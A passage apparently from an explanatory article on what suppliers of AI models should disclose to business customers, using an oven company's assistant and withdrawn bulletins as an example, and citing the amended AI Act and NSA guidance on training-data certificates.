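Suppliers know things that users can't find out by chatting with an assistant. For each answer, the oven company's assistant should show whether it used a retrieved document, and that document's date and status. The company should also tell customers when it last trained the model, whether it removed, corrected or merely labelled withdrawn bulletins, and how quickly it acts on reported errors. Its test results should include both wrong answers and unnecessary refusals, since a supplier can reduce either one by allowing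 more of the other.

Some of this may become a legal duty. Under the amended AI Act, if another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must generally tell it about known limitations and failure modes, unless the original provider clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The guidance from the NSA and its partners also advises customers to ask for a formal certificate that a model's training data contained no known compromised data. Such a certificate might not cover an honest mistake under an accurate heading, so the hotel chain should ask specifically whether the withdrawn bulletins were in the training data.
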